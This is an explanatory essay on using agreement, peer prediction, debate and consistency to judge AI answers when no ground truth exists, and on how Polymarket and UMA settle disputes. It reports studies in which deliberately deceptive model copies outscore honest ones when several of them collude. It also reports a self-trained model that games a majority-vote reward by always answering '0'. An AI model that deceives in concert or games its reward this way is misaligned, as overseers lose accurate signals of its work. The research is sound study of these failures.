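Most peer payments compare short answers, but language models usually write long ones. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, get around this by having another language model, the "expert", make the comparison. Suppose models A and B have both answered a question about tenancy law. The expert estimates how likely B was to write exactly what it wrote, first without seeing A's answer and then after reading it. A's score is

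ln(probability after reading A's answer) − ln(probability before).

A earns 0.92 if the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and loses 0.69 if it falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The real probability of an answer several hundred words long is tiny, but the payoff depends only on the ratio between the new probability and the old one. The scheme relies on good answers helping the expert more than bad ones do. A model that solves a hard problem can help the expert guess where weaker models will go wrong, but a model that fails is little help in predicting a correct solution.

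If all the models and experts share a prior, honest answers form an equilibrium whose reward is at least as high as that of any other. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when priors differ by a limited amount, as long as there are enough models and experts. Neither result rules out several models lying together.

In the training experiment, the researchers first made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) Four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of about 37,000 on 85 subjects. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers by peer prediction. Training the less truthful model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones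 restored most of its lost accuracy. Training worked less well when a model graded the answers directly, even a model with 7 billion parameters. Peer prediction made little difference to an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained to deceive.

Weak experts were often better than strong ones at telling honest models from deceptive ones. Models that graded answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models five to twenty times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out most of the answer itself, so it learns little from another model's answer, while a weak expert depends on what it reads, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one hurts it a lot.

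A weak expert doesn't reliably favor honest answers, though. A 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model above the deceptive copy on 80% of questions. A 3-billion-parameter expert scoring a 7-billion-parameter model did so on only 44% of questions, which is worse than chance.

An honest answer can also be wrong. The table shows how closely scores tracked correctness in a test with four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A correlation of 0 means the scores were uninformative, and a negative correlation means wrong answers tended to score higher.

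| Parameters of the expert or marker | Correlation with correctness, peer prediction | Correlation with correctness, direct marking |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no result are always low, and that the correlation rises to 0.50 when they average scores and accuracy by subject. That may explain why the correlations are small, but not why two of them are negative. Their account of weak experts doesn't explain the negative correlations either, because it predicts only that scores become less informative as the expert improves.

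The results also depended on the subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, almost zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Deceptive models can also outscore honest ones when there are enough of them. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored better. The 360-million-parameter expert was less susceptible to this, though its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

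The choice of expert has a hidden dependence on known answers. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several models on a small set of tasks whose answers are known and keeping whichever works best, as they did. An operator who skipped this step and picked the largest expert in the table would have rewarded wrong answers and couldn't have detected the mistake from the scores alone.

### Training a model on its own majority answer

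An operator might go further and retrain its agents on the verdicts they reach together. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried a simple version of this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. The model attempted each problem 32 times. The most common answer counted as correct, and each attempt that reached it earned a reward of 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the model to make rewarded behaviour more likely before it moved on to new problems.

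The early results were good. The model became about twice as accurate on competition problems it hadn't trained on. On two of the three sets of training problems, it did about as well as a model rewarded for correct answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached three-quarters of that model's final accuracy.

With longer training on the hard set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and later collapsed, wiping out the gains just as the reward jumped. The model had started to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. An operator seeing only the rewards would have mistaken the collapse for an improvement. The same thing happened on an easier set after more than two passes through the problems.

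This happened because of how the reward is calculated. If 20 of the 32 attempts agree, the average reward is 0.625, while a model that answers "0" to everything always agrees with itself and earns 1.

Even without this trick, the reward can reinforce a mistake. According to a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), training makes the model increasingly certain of its most likely answer to a problem, whether or not that answer is right. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, training would eventually make it always right, but with the figures reversed it would always be wrong. The early gains therefore depend on the model's most likely answer being right on most problems. This hidden anchor comes from what the model learned about mathematics before the experiment.

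When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the 30 problems of a single test, its answer to nearly every problem stopped varying from one attempt to the next, but its accuracy stayed high. They suspect that with so few problems, the model became consistent on each one before training put any pressure on it to find a shortcut that worked on all of them.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the collapse. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on majority votes reasoned correctly but then answered "0" to reach consensus. The paper's remedy, which adds rephrased versions of the questions, was more stable. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested rewards for majority answers and for the model's own confidence. Under prolonged training, every model eventually failed except one specialised in mathematics, and that one also collapsed when rewarded for confidence.

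*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when majority votes can replace verification, but says it is still unclear more broadly when training without known answers works. It also warns that models trained this way can improve because of spurious rewards, or because they have already seen the test material. Some of the early improvement may therefore have little to do with agreement.

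Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse. The first was to set aside 1% of the hard problems, about 174 of them, and use their true answers to decide when to stop training. This kept the model close to its best performance on every other test. The second was to train only on the original model's majority answers, without ever updating them. Training then stayed stable and worked about as well, but the original model's mistakes stayed in the labels. The third was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which considerably delayed the collapse. They could pick these out without true answers, by how often the original model agreed with itself. But this remedy would be hard to apply to a reality market, which exists mainly to price claims that agents find difficult.

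### Does debate help?

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that five copies of a model scored higher on average when they voted on their first answers than when they debated before voting. In the debates, each copy answered alone, then read other copies' answers and revised its own for two, three or five rounds before a final vote. On average over seven sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1% alone, 76.9% by voting without debate, and 73.8% with the best form of debate. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

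Their explanation treats each agent's belief as an urn of balls. Suppose five agents each have an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each answers correctly with probability 0.6. After every round, each agent adds one ball for each answer it sees, including its own. On average, three of the five new balls will be right and two wrong, giving six right balls out of ten, so the expected probability of a correct answer is still 0.6. In a particular debate the probability might rise to 0.8 or fall to 0.3, but the gains and losses cancel out on average. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.

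Voting doesn't have this limitation. If five agents are each independently right with probability 0.6, the majority is right 68% of the time.

The theorem requires that the agents an agent listens to have, on average, the same belief in the right answer as the agent itself. It also treats each answer as one more ball, however good the reasons behind it. Honest traders with independent evidence are different. In the running example, an agent with one favourable test believes the claim with probability 0.8. If the claim is true, the next agent's test is favourable 80% of the time, and the average belief rises to

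0.8 × 0.941 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.853.

New evidence therefore moves beliefs towards the truth on average. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) makes a similar reply to Choi and colleagues, noting that their result applies to agents with identical inputs. It gives each of its agents different information.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) recounts another reply, a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat voting. The theorem assumes that a good answer anywhere in the group raises everyone's expected accuracy in the next round. The urn model rules this out, so the two theorems don't contradict each other. The dispute is about whether real models recognise good answers.

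Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained agents to state their confidence and to take account of one another's. They also began each debate with a more varied set of answers, which raised from 79% to 91% the chance that at least one of Qwen's five answers was right. The combination beat voting in all eight comparisons for each of two models, by between 0.2 and 7.1 percentage points. The training relied on known answers, because it rewarded agents for being right and for being confident only when they were right. The benefit seems to carry over to some extent, since accuracy also improved on two sets of questions that the training hadn't covered. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) also relies on true answers, using training to bring each agent's private criticism of the debate into line with them.

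Choi and colleagues showed how much such an anchor could help. When they stopped agents from abandoning a right answer, average accuracy after five rounds of debate rose to 82.9%, but this requires knowing the answer. When agents instead sometimes copied the majority, accuracy after two rounds was 76.3%, still slightly below that of a simple vote.

A newer model, Qwen3-4B, did better without special training. In *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ordinary debate among copies of the model averaged 74.8% on eight tests, compared with 71.6% for voting on a similar computing budget. About four-fifths of that difference comes from one test of sixty moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%. The researchers don't claim that debate is generally better.

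They also have more direct evidence that models respond to good reasoning. They showed a model correct and incorrect explanations of equal length, with the final answers removed. The correct explanations moved it further towards the right answer than the incorrect ones did. Here the model's own ability to check an argument anchors its answers to the truth, and Hubinger's method needs the same ability from its human judge.

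But debate can remove useful disagreement. In one group of four agents that Zhao and colleagues tested, at least one agent had the right answer to 84% of the questions before the debate. After five rounds this had fallen to 76%, the same as the majority's accuracy, so there was no correct minority left for a checker to find. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that even one round can erase the disagreement that verification needs. An operator that wants to know which claims to check should therefore record its agents' answers before they debate.

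### How often models make the same mistake

Agreement between models is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the set covering 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the set covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

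Random guessing is a low baseline for how often models make the same mistake. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common might often choose the same one. But a tempting wrong answer misleads a market regardless of why the models find it tempting.

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak agents with strong ones may therefore reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones harder to detect by comparing answers.

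Kim and colleagues also used models to mark other models' answers. Each marker scored weaker models too high, because it accepted mistakes that it shared with them, and stronger models too low, because it rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong itself. Some markers inflated scores especially for models from their own company. If the oracle judging whether model A is better than model B came from A's developer, it might favour A even if nobody intended that.

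Measurements in two 2026 papers support this. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* asked four OpenAI models to find the step at which an AI agent's work had gone wrong. The two GPT-6 judges agreed with each other far more than with the two older models, so the paper counts the panel as two lineages instead of four independent opinions. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* compared five models with human readers using kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Two frontier models from different companies scored 0.60 with each other but only 0.21 with a professional team. The human readers scored only about 0.20 with one another, so the models may not be wrong, but their agreement doesn't confirm that they are right.

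### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Shared errors matter most when an operator estimates its judges' reliability from how often they agree. Suppose half the claims are true, and three AI judges each decide 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones correctly. If their errors are independent, any two judges agree on 68% of claims, the same rate as any two agents' tests in the running example.

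The operator can also work backwards from agreement to accuracy. If equally accurate judges agree on a share A of claims, their accuracy is

(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

With A = 0.68, the square root is 0.6 and the accuracy is 80%. The operator can calculate this without checking any claims, but must assume that the judges beat chance, because judges that are right only 20% of the time would also agree on 68% of claims.

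Three judges are enough even if their accuracies differ. A judge's edge is defined here as twice its accuracy minus 1, so 80% accuracy is an edge of 0.6. For each pair, twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of the two edges. If the first judge agrees with the second on 74% of claims and with the third on 66%, while the second and third agree on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The square of the first judge's edge is then 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so its edge is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same method gives 80% for the second judge and 70% for the third. Two judges wouldn't be enough, because they give only one product for two unknown edges.

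Now suppose that all three judges are 80% accurate again, but on three claims in every eight they all repeat what they read on the same website, which is right 80% of the time. On the other five they judge independently. Each judge is still right on 80% of claims, but any two now agree on

3/8 + 5/8 × 0.68 = 80%

of them. The formula turns this into an accuracy of 88.7%.

The error looks worse when the operator combines the verdicts. If three judges were each 88.7% accurate and erred independently, their majority would be wrong on 3.5% of claims. The actual majority is wrong on 14%, four times as many.

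The judges' errors in this example have a correlation of 0.375, which is lower than the 0.53 to 0.69 Kota found among the models that resolved Kalshi questions. For judges that are right 80% of the time, correlations in that range would produce estimates of 92% to 95%.

Tests on real models show the same kind of bias. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) applied two methods that estimate models' accuracy without an answer key. Both ranked the models almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97 between the estimated and true rankings. But both overestimated every model's accuracy, one by an average of 14 percentage points and the other by 10.

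The rankings were still useful. When the two methods gave more weight to the models they rated highly, the combined answers were right 71.3% and 71.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% for a simple majority vote. An operator could use agreement this way to decide which agents to give more weight, but a price also has to reflect how likely they are to be right. For that, Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to calibrate the error rates for each combination of judge and model.

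## Can proof and consistency take the place of an outcome?

An operator that can't find out whether a claim is true can still check whether the prices of related claims are consistent. Suppose "model A is better than model B" trades at 50 cents and its negation trades at 70 cents. Exactly one of the two is true, so a trader can profit without knowing which. The trader buys a pair of contracts, one on each claim, from the operator for $1, as traders could from the bank in Hanson's idea futures, and sells the pair for $1.20.

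Trades like this push the two prices towards a total of $1 and stop when the total reaches $1, because no sure profit is left. This is true whether the claim is priced at $0.90 and its negation at $0.10, or the other way round.

### What a sure profit reveals

A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities for a finite set of events allow no Dutch book if and only if they fit some probability distribution. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using this theorem to test AI models. A tester asks a model for the probabilities of logically related events, then computes the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. That profit is zero only if the answers obey every rule of probability, and the tester can compute it without knowing what happened.

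*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a model put the chance that a share's return would fall in one range at 0.4000, in the next range at 0.3833, and in either at 0.8167. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A trader who buys a third of a contract on each separate range and sells a third of a contract on the combined range gains (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 1.1 cents, wherever the return falls.

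The test detects only contradictions. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that all share prices will rise by exactly 150% is consistent. With ten logically unconnected claims, all 1,024 ways of declaring each one true or false pass the test, though only one is right.

But consistency can carry information from one claim to another. Suppose traders agree that model A has an even chance of winning a certain test, and that the probability that A is better is 0.9 if it wins and 0.2 if it loses. The price of "model A is better" should then be 0.55. If somebody runs the test and A wins, consistency requires the price to rise to 0.9, but the new information comes from the test.

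### Betting on mathematics

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, designed a market in mathematical statements, where proofs take the place of outcomes. They wanted a way to assign sensible probabilities to statements nobody has yet proved or refuted, such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7".

Ordinary probability theory can't do this. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. In logic, any statement implies a true one, so if the digit is a 7, a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Full consistency would require knowing all of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow prices to contain contradictions, as long as no efficient trader can keep making money from them.

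Each share is worth $1 if its statement is true. A proof process publishes a growing list of theorems. By day 100, for example, it might have published every theorem that the standard axioms of arithmetic can prove in at most 100 characters. The traders are computer programs that read past prices and place orders. They must be efficient, meaning their running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the day number.

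Traders can profit before a proof settles the statement they have bet on. Suppose the process has proved that at least one of two statements is true, but not which. If their shares cost 30 and 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 70 cents, and together they will be worth at least $1. The market values a trader's shares under every combination of true and false statements that fits the proofs published so far. A trader exploits the market if its worst possible loss stays bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. If no efficient trader can exploit the prices, the market is a "logical inductor".

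Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any proof process. For any one trader, one can find prices at which it doesn't trade. Their algorithm combines many traders into one, adds more each day, and sets prices at which the combined trader makes almost no trades. As Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh summarise the argument, if any single trader could exploit these prices, its growing wealth would let the combined trader exploit them too. But the combined trader hardly trades, so it can't gain without limit.

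The price of every statement converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a simple program could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20 cents a share each time. In the limit, the prices are also consistent with one another, and the price is $1 for any statement that the process proves and $0 for any that it refutes.

The price of a statement that the axioms can neither prove nor refute converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. This limit and the limit for the statement's negation add up to 1, but no proof ever settles a bet on either, so the requirement doesn't fix the exact price. Two logical inductors could use the same proof process and converge to different prices.

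Prices can become sensible long before a claim is proved. For very distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10%, assuming the digits can't be predicted efficiently. Traders who notice how often a 7 turns up profit when other digits are proved, and they then set the price for digits that nobody has computed. Similarly, a reality market might price an unsettled claim well if it resembled many claims that had been settled.

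Prices in this market follow what the proof process publishes, so if it published a false statement, the price of that statement would go to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues also call their algorithm impractical, because it uses computing power inefficiently and they can offer only poor bounds on how long prices take to converge. An operator could use the idea for claims about mathematics or software, where a program can check proofs, but no process proves which model is the better lawyer.

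Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that the market takes its axioms for granted, so it can't give anyone a reason to trust them. They would prefer a market in which people trust a mathematical theory because traders who rely on it make money.

### Claims that no observation can settle

Their 2024 paper on betting describes a market that pays out on concrete facts instead of proofs, but many claims can't be settled by any single fact.

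A contract on a verifiable claim, such as "there is a white swan", can pay $1 when somebody finds one. A contract on a falsifiable claim, such as "all swans are white", can pay $1 immediately, which the holder must return if a black swan turns up. Neither contract works for "there are infinitely many primes", which means that for every number there is a larger prime. No finite list of primes verifies this claim, and no finite stretch of numbers without a prime refutes it.

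The operator could pay according to whether the claim holds among the numbers checked so far, but these partial checks can keep giving the wrong answer forever, as in the earlier example of a largest whole number. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable payment rule always converges to the right payout for claims with four or more alternating layers of "there is" and "for every".

They use a game devised by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka instead. The holder of a contract defends the claim, and an opponent attacks it. The holder chooses a finite set of examples wherever the claim contains "there is", and the opponent chooses a finite set of test cases wherever it contains "for every". The choices continue until only a concrete, checkable statement is left. The holder receives $1 if this statement is true and nothing if it is false.

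In the game about primes, the opponent might choose 100. The holder wins by answering 101, which anyone can check is a prime larger than 100. The holder can answer any other choice by searching upwards until it finds a prime. For the false claim that some whole number is at least as large as every whole number, the holder has to choose first. If it chooses a million, the opponent wins by choosing a million and one.

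The price of a claim is what traders will pay to play the holder's side. In the theoretical version of the market, every possible trading program eventually joins with a limited budget. Prices converge, because if they kept fluctuating, a program could buy low and sell high forever. If some program can win as the holder against every opposing program, the price approaches $1, because otherwise that program could keep buying the contract for less than $1 and winning $1. If some program can always win as the opponent, the price approaches $0.

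But a claim can be true even if no program can always win by defending it. One example is the claim that for every computer program, there is a number of steps after which it has either stopped or will never stop. This is true because a program that stops does so after some number of steps, and for a program that never stops, any number will do. To be sure of winning, the holder would need a method for finding such a number for any program the opponent chooses. That method would reveal which programs eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved that no such method exists. The opponent can't be sure of winning either, because whichever program it chooses, a holder could name a large enough number.

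The theorem doesn't determine the price of such a claim. The price converges, but Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh don't know what the limit means, and they show that the limits can't all obey the usual rules of probability.

Another practical problem is that one side's winning moves may be much harder to compute than the other's, so the price could reflect the cost of playing as well as the chance of winning. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest a separate market where traders buy the programs that play for them, with the cost added back to the price of the claim. It is also unclear how an automated market maker should play when it holds one side of a contract.

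The game still needs an anchor, because somebody has to check the concrete statement at the end. But it lets checks on particular facts support a price for a claim about infinitely many of them, such as the share of tenancy-law questions that model A would get right in an endless series of tests. The game can't handle claims that don't break down into checkable facts. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the example of "Bob committed the crime". No future observation will reveal this directly, though if it's true, other observations become more likely, such as the discovery of evidence against Bob, or missing office supplies at a company that hires him. They leave bets on such claims as a much more ambitious problem, and "model A is the better lawyer" may be one of them.

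### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Consistency could still be useful as a sign of which agents to trust. Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions based on news articles. All the questions were about events after the models' training data ended, and the researchers knew the answers. They generated groups of related questions, such as a question and its negation, and put each question separately to forecasters that ran on eight language models from 2024, with various prompts.

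The researchers measured inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee if Hanson's market maker offered the forecasts as prices. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

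| What the forecasters were compared on | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) within the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) within the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten consistency rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
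| Errors on a test of college-level knowledge | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Consistency predicted accuracy only a little better than an ordinary exam did, so much of the correlation may reflect that better models do better at everything. A second, statistical measure of inconsistency predicted accuracy better, with overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The rule about a claim and its negation is the easiest for an operator to apply, but on the news questions, forecasters that followed it more closely tended to be less accurate. All these correlations compare forecasters rather than individual claims, so they might help an operator choose between two agents, but they don't show which of an agent's forecasts are wrong.

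Contradictions were common even in the better models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini broke the negation rule in 58% of cases on questions from the forecasting sites. A case counted as a violation if the error was at least as serious as giving a claim 50% and its negation 60%.

Newer models seem to do better when they consider related outcomes of a single event together. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two checks of this kind. But Andrews and Sarkar found contradictions in fifteen models, including several from 2026, when they asked about each event in a separate session. They gave each model a share's returns over the previous sixty days and asked for the probabilities of fourteen overlapping events on the next trading day. Across 100 cases, the average profit a trader could guarantee ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar of contracts for the most consistent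 model to 19.9 cents for the least.

More consistent models again tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. But Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, even though inconsistency varied by a factor of about a hundred. The correlation may also be partly misleading, because some models' training data could have included the actual returns, and a model that had memorized them would do well on both measures.

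Small changes to the questions had large effects on consistency. Andrews and Sarkar tested this on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of the fifteen models. It became less consistent when the request mentioned that the sender's phone battery was at 70%. When they asked about all fourteen events at once, the contradictions almost disappeared, although the model had no more information about the share than before.

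### Does enforcing consistency improve forecasts?

Inconsistent forecasts must contain an error, but correcting the inconsistency may not make every forecast more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. This is impossible, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The smallest correction sets both forecasts to 45%. If the right figures were 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. But if they were 40% and 30%, the correction moves the first forecast from the right figure to a wrong one.

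The correction does guarantee an improvement for the two forecasts taken together:

| Result | Total squared error before | Total squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate doesn't win by 1% | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| The candidate wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| The candidate wins by at least 5% | 0.610 | 0.605 |

The total error falls by at least 0.005 whatever the outcome, for the same reason that a trader could make a sure profit from the original forecasts. But the guaranteed reduction is small when the contradiction is small, and the forecast that matters most may not improve. Once the forecasts are consistent, no further reduction is guaranteed, however wrong they are.

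Paleka and colleagues tried such corrections on forecasts by GPT-4o mini. The corrected forecasts followed the rules used to correct them more closely, but weren't reliably more accurate or more consistent with other rules. The researchers also warn against relying on a few rules in training, because a forecaster that answers 50% to everything would satisfy several.

Yuan and colleagues got better results by also using the reasoning behind each forecast. GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast each question along with several related ones, explaining its reasoning each time. A smaller model then read the whole group and gave new forecasts. The researchers had trained this model on past questions, rewarding it for accuracy, for consistency and for staying close to the original forecasts. They tested it on 1,587 later questions, where it cut the Brier score by 9.3% and removed more than four-fifths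 of the inconsistency. They also tried several variations and simpler methods:

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% |
| Trained without the reward for consistency | −9.7% |
| Reads ten attempts at the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% |
| Average of ten forecasts by GPT-5.1 | −6.6% |
| GPT-5.1 does the smaller model's job, without the training | −5.8% |
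| Smallest correction that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% |
| Trained without access to the reasoning | −2.7% |
| GPT-5.1 makes the forecasts consistent without seeing the reasoning | +4.0% |

Removing either the reward for consistency or the related questions made no significant difference to accuracy, but removing the reasoning eliminated most of the improvement. The gain therefore seems to have come mainly from reviewing the evidence a second time. Training on known outcomes may have added to it, but the trained model's results didn't differ significantly from those of GPT-5.1 in the same role.

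Improving accuracy may help consistency more than the reverse. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model only for predicting outcomes correctly and found that it also contradicted itself less. True answers never contradict one another, so forecasts close enough to them must be nearly consistent. But forecasts can become consistent without getting any closer to the truth. A contradiction is most useful to an operator as an easily detected sign that at least one of a few prices is wrong, and so a reason to check those claims first.

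## Who decides disputed claims in the markets that run today?

Contradictory prices show an operator which claims to check, but someone still has to check them. Markets that handle real money can't wait for an endless series of checks, because their traders expect to be paid, so they make one decision final. Kalshi and Verifact leave that decision to their own staff, and Kalshi also has a committee for ambiguous cases. Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, leaves it to the mostly anonymous holders of a digital token called UMA.

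Polymarket's own employees used to decide disputes. According to The Wall Street Journal, the company handed the job to UMA in early 2022, when it reached a settlement with an American regulator. Relying on UMA's scattered token holders helped Polymarket argue that it was an offshore platform outside American rules.

### From a proposed answer to a vote

Polymarket describes the procedure as follows:

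1. Once the outcome seems to be known, anyone can propose an answer and post a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the answer by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer becomes final, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. A challenge leads to a second proposal, which people can challenge in the same way.
4. If somebody challenges the second proposal too, people have 24 to 48 hours to submit evidence on Discord, a chat service.
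5. UMA holders then vote for about 48 hours, with more weight for those who hold more tokens.

Someone who proposes an answer that is wrong or too early loses their bond. For markets on whether a price will rise over a fixed period, a program decides the outcome instead. It compares two average prices from a data feed, so the same data always give the same result.

Few markets reach a vote. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. A first dispute only leads to a new proposal, and Polymarket says 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote.

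In the other markets, the answer stands because nobody kept objecting. The lack of objection is good evidence when the fact is obvious and a lot of money depends on it, but wrong answers still sometimes stand. In July 2025, a $217,000 market on a baseball game resolved in favour of the Dodgers even though the Astros had won 18–1, as CryptoSlate reported in *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky 'suit' market*.

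### A reward for agreeing

UMA's voters must lock up, or "stake," their tokens as a deposit. According to UMA's documentation page *DVM 2.0*, the system launched in 2023 with a penalty of 0.1% of a voter's stake for each wrong or missed vote. The penalties go to the voters who were right. A vote counts only if voters with at least 5 million tokens take part and voters with 65% of staked tokens agree. Otherwise it moves to another round.

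"Right" here means agreeing with the result. UMA's *Tech Architecture*, an older page, states that the system rewards those who voted with the majority.

Suppose a voter has staked 10,000 tokens, and 93% of the votes end up on one side. Voting with the majority earns about 0.75 tokens, and voting with the minority costs 10. If the voter thinks there is a 90% chance that the majority will say "no", voting "yes" loses 8.9 tokens on average and voting "no" loses only 0.3. The voter's own opinion of the right answer doesn't enter the calculation. The system pays voters for matching the majority, so it has the weaknesses that such payments have in theory. Not voting also costs 10 tokens, so a voter who has no idea what happened does better to guess what the others will say.

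UMA's *The Power of Blind Consensus* (2025) argues that the truth is usually the best guess about how others will vote. It calls the truth a Schelling point, an answer that people converge on without communicating because it is the obvious choice. To keep voters from copying one another, UMA has them submit their votes in scrambled form during the first 24 hours and reveal them during the next 24. UMA reports that it has settled more than 55,000 questions, 98.2% of them without a dispute.

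The argument is convincing for election results and football scores. But a question reaches a vote only after two challenges, so these votes include many cases where the answer isn't obvious. The voters also aren't isolated, since they can see each other's arguments on Discord before casting their hidden votes. A startup called UMA.rocks lets holders pool their tokens and leave the voting to a committee. It cast 8% of the votes in recent disputes, and some traders treat it as a guide to how the rest will vote.

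### Voters who have bet on the answer

UMA holders can vote on disputes over their own bets. An analysis of a year of blockchain and Polymarket data, published by the Journal in May 2026, linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had bet on the result. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held over half the votes.

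The penalty for voting with the minority does little to deter such voters. Someone with $100,000 of staked tokens risks losing $100 on each vote, and even a modest bet can win more than that.

James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money and wanted someone to blame. UMA.rocks had dismissed a voter known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout denied manipulating anything but admitted that he routinely bet on disputes he voted on. He argued that this made him more careful, because voters with nothing at stake spend "five minutes max" on research.

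Scout has a point about effort, since the hope of profit also makes traders do research. But ordinary traders profit only by being right about something they don't control, whereas Scout could help decide the answer he had bet on.

The Journal's figures show that voters had the opportunity to cheat, not that they did. A dispute counted among the 300 even if only one voter had a small bet. The concentration of votes is more worrying. Tim Craig of DL News reported that in March 2025, a $7 million market on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States resolved to "yes" although the countries had no official agreement. A single actor settled it with 25% of the voting power, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026).

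### Was it a suit?

The best-known dispute was about clothes. A 2025 market asked whether Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, would appear in public in a suit between 22 May and 30 June. On 24 June he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The BBC and the New York Post were among the outlets that called this a suit. Others objected that the pieces didn't match and that he wore no tie, as Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*

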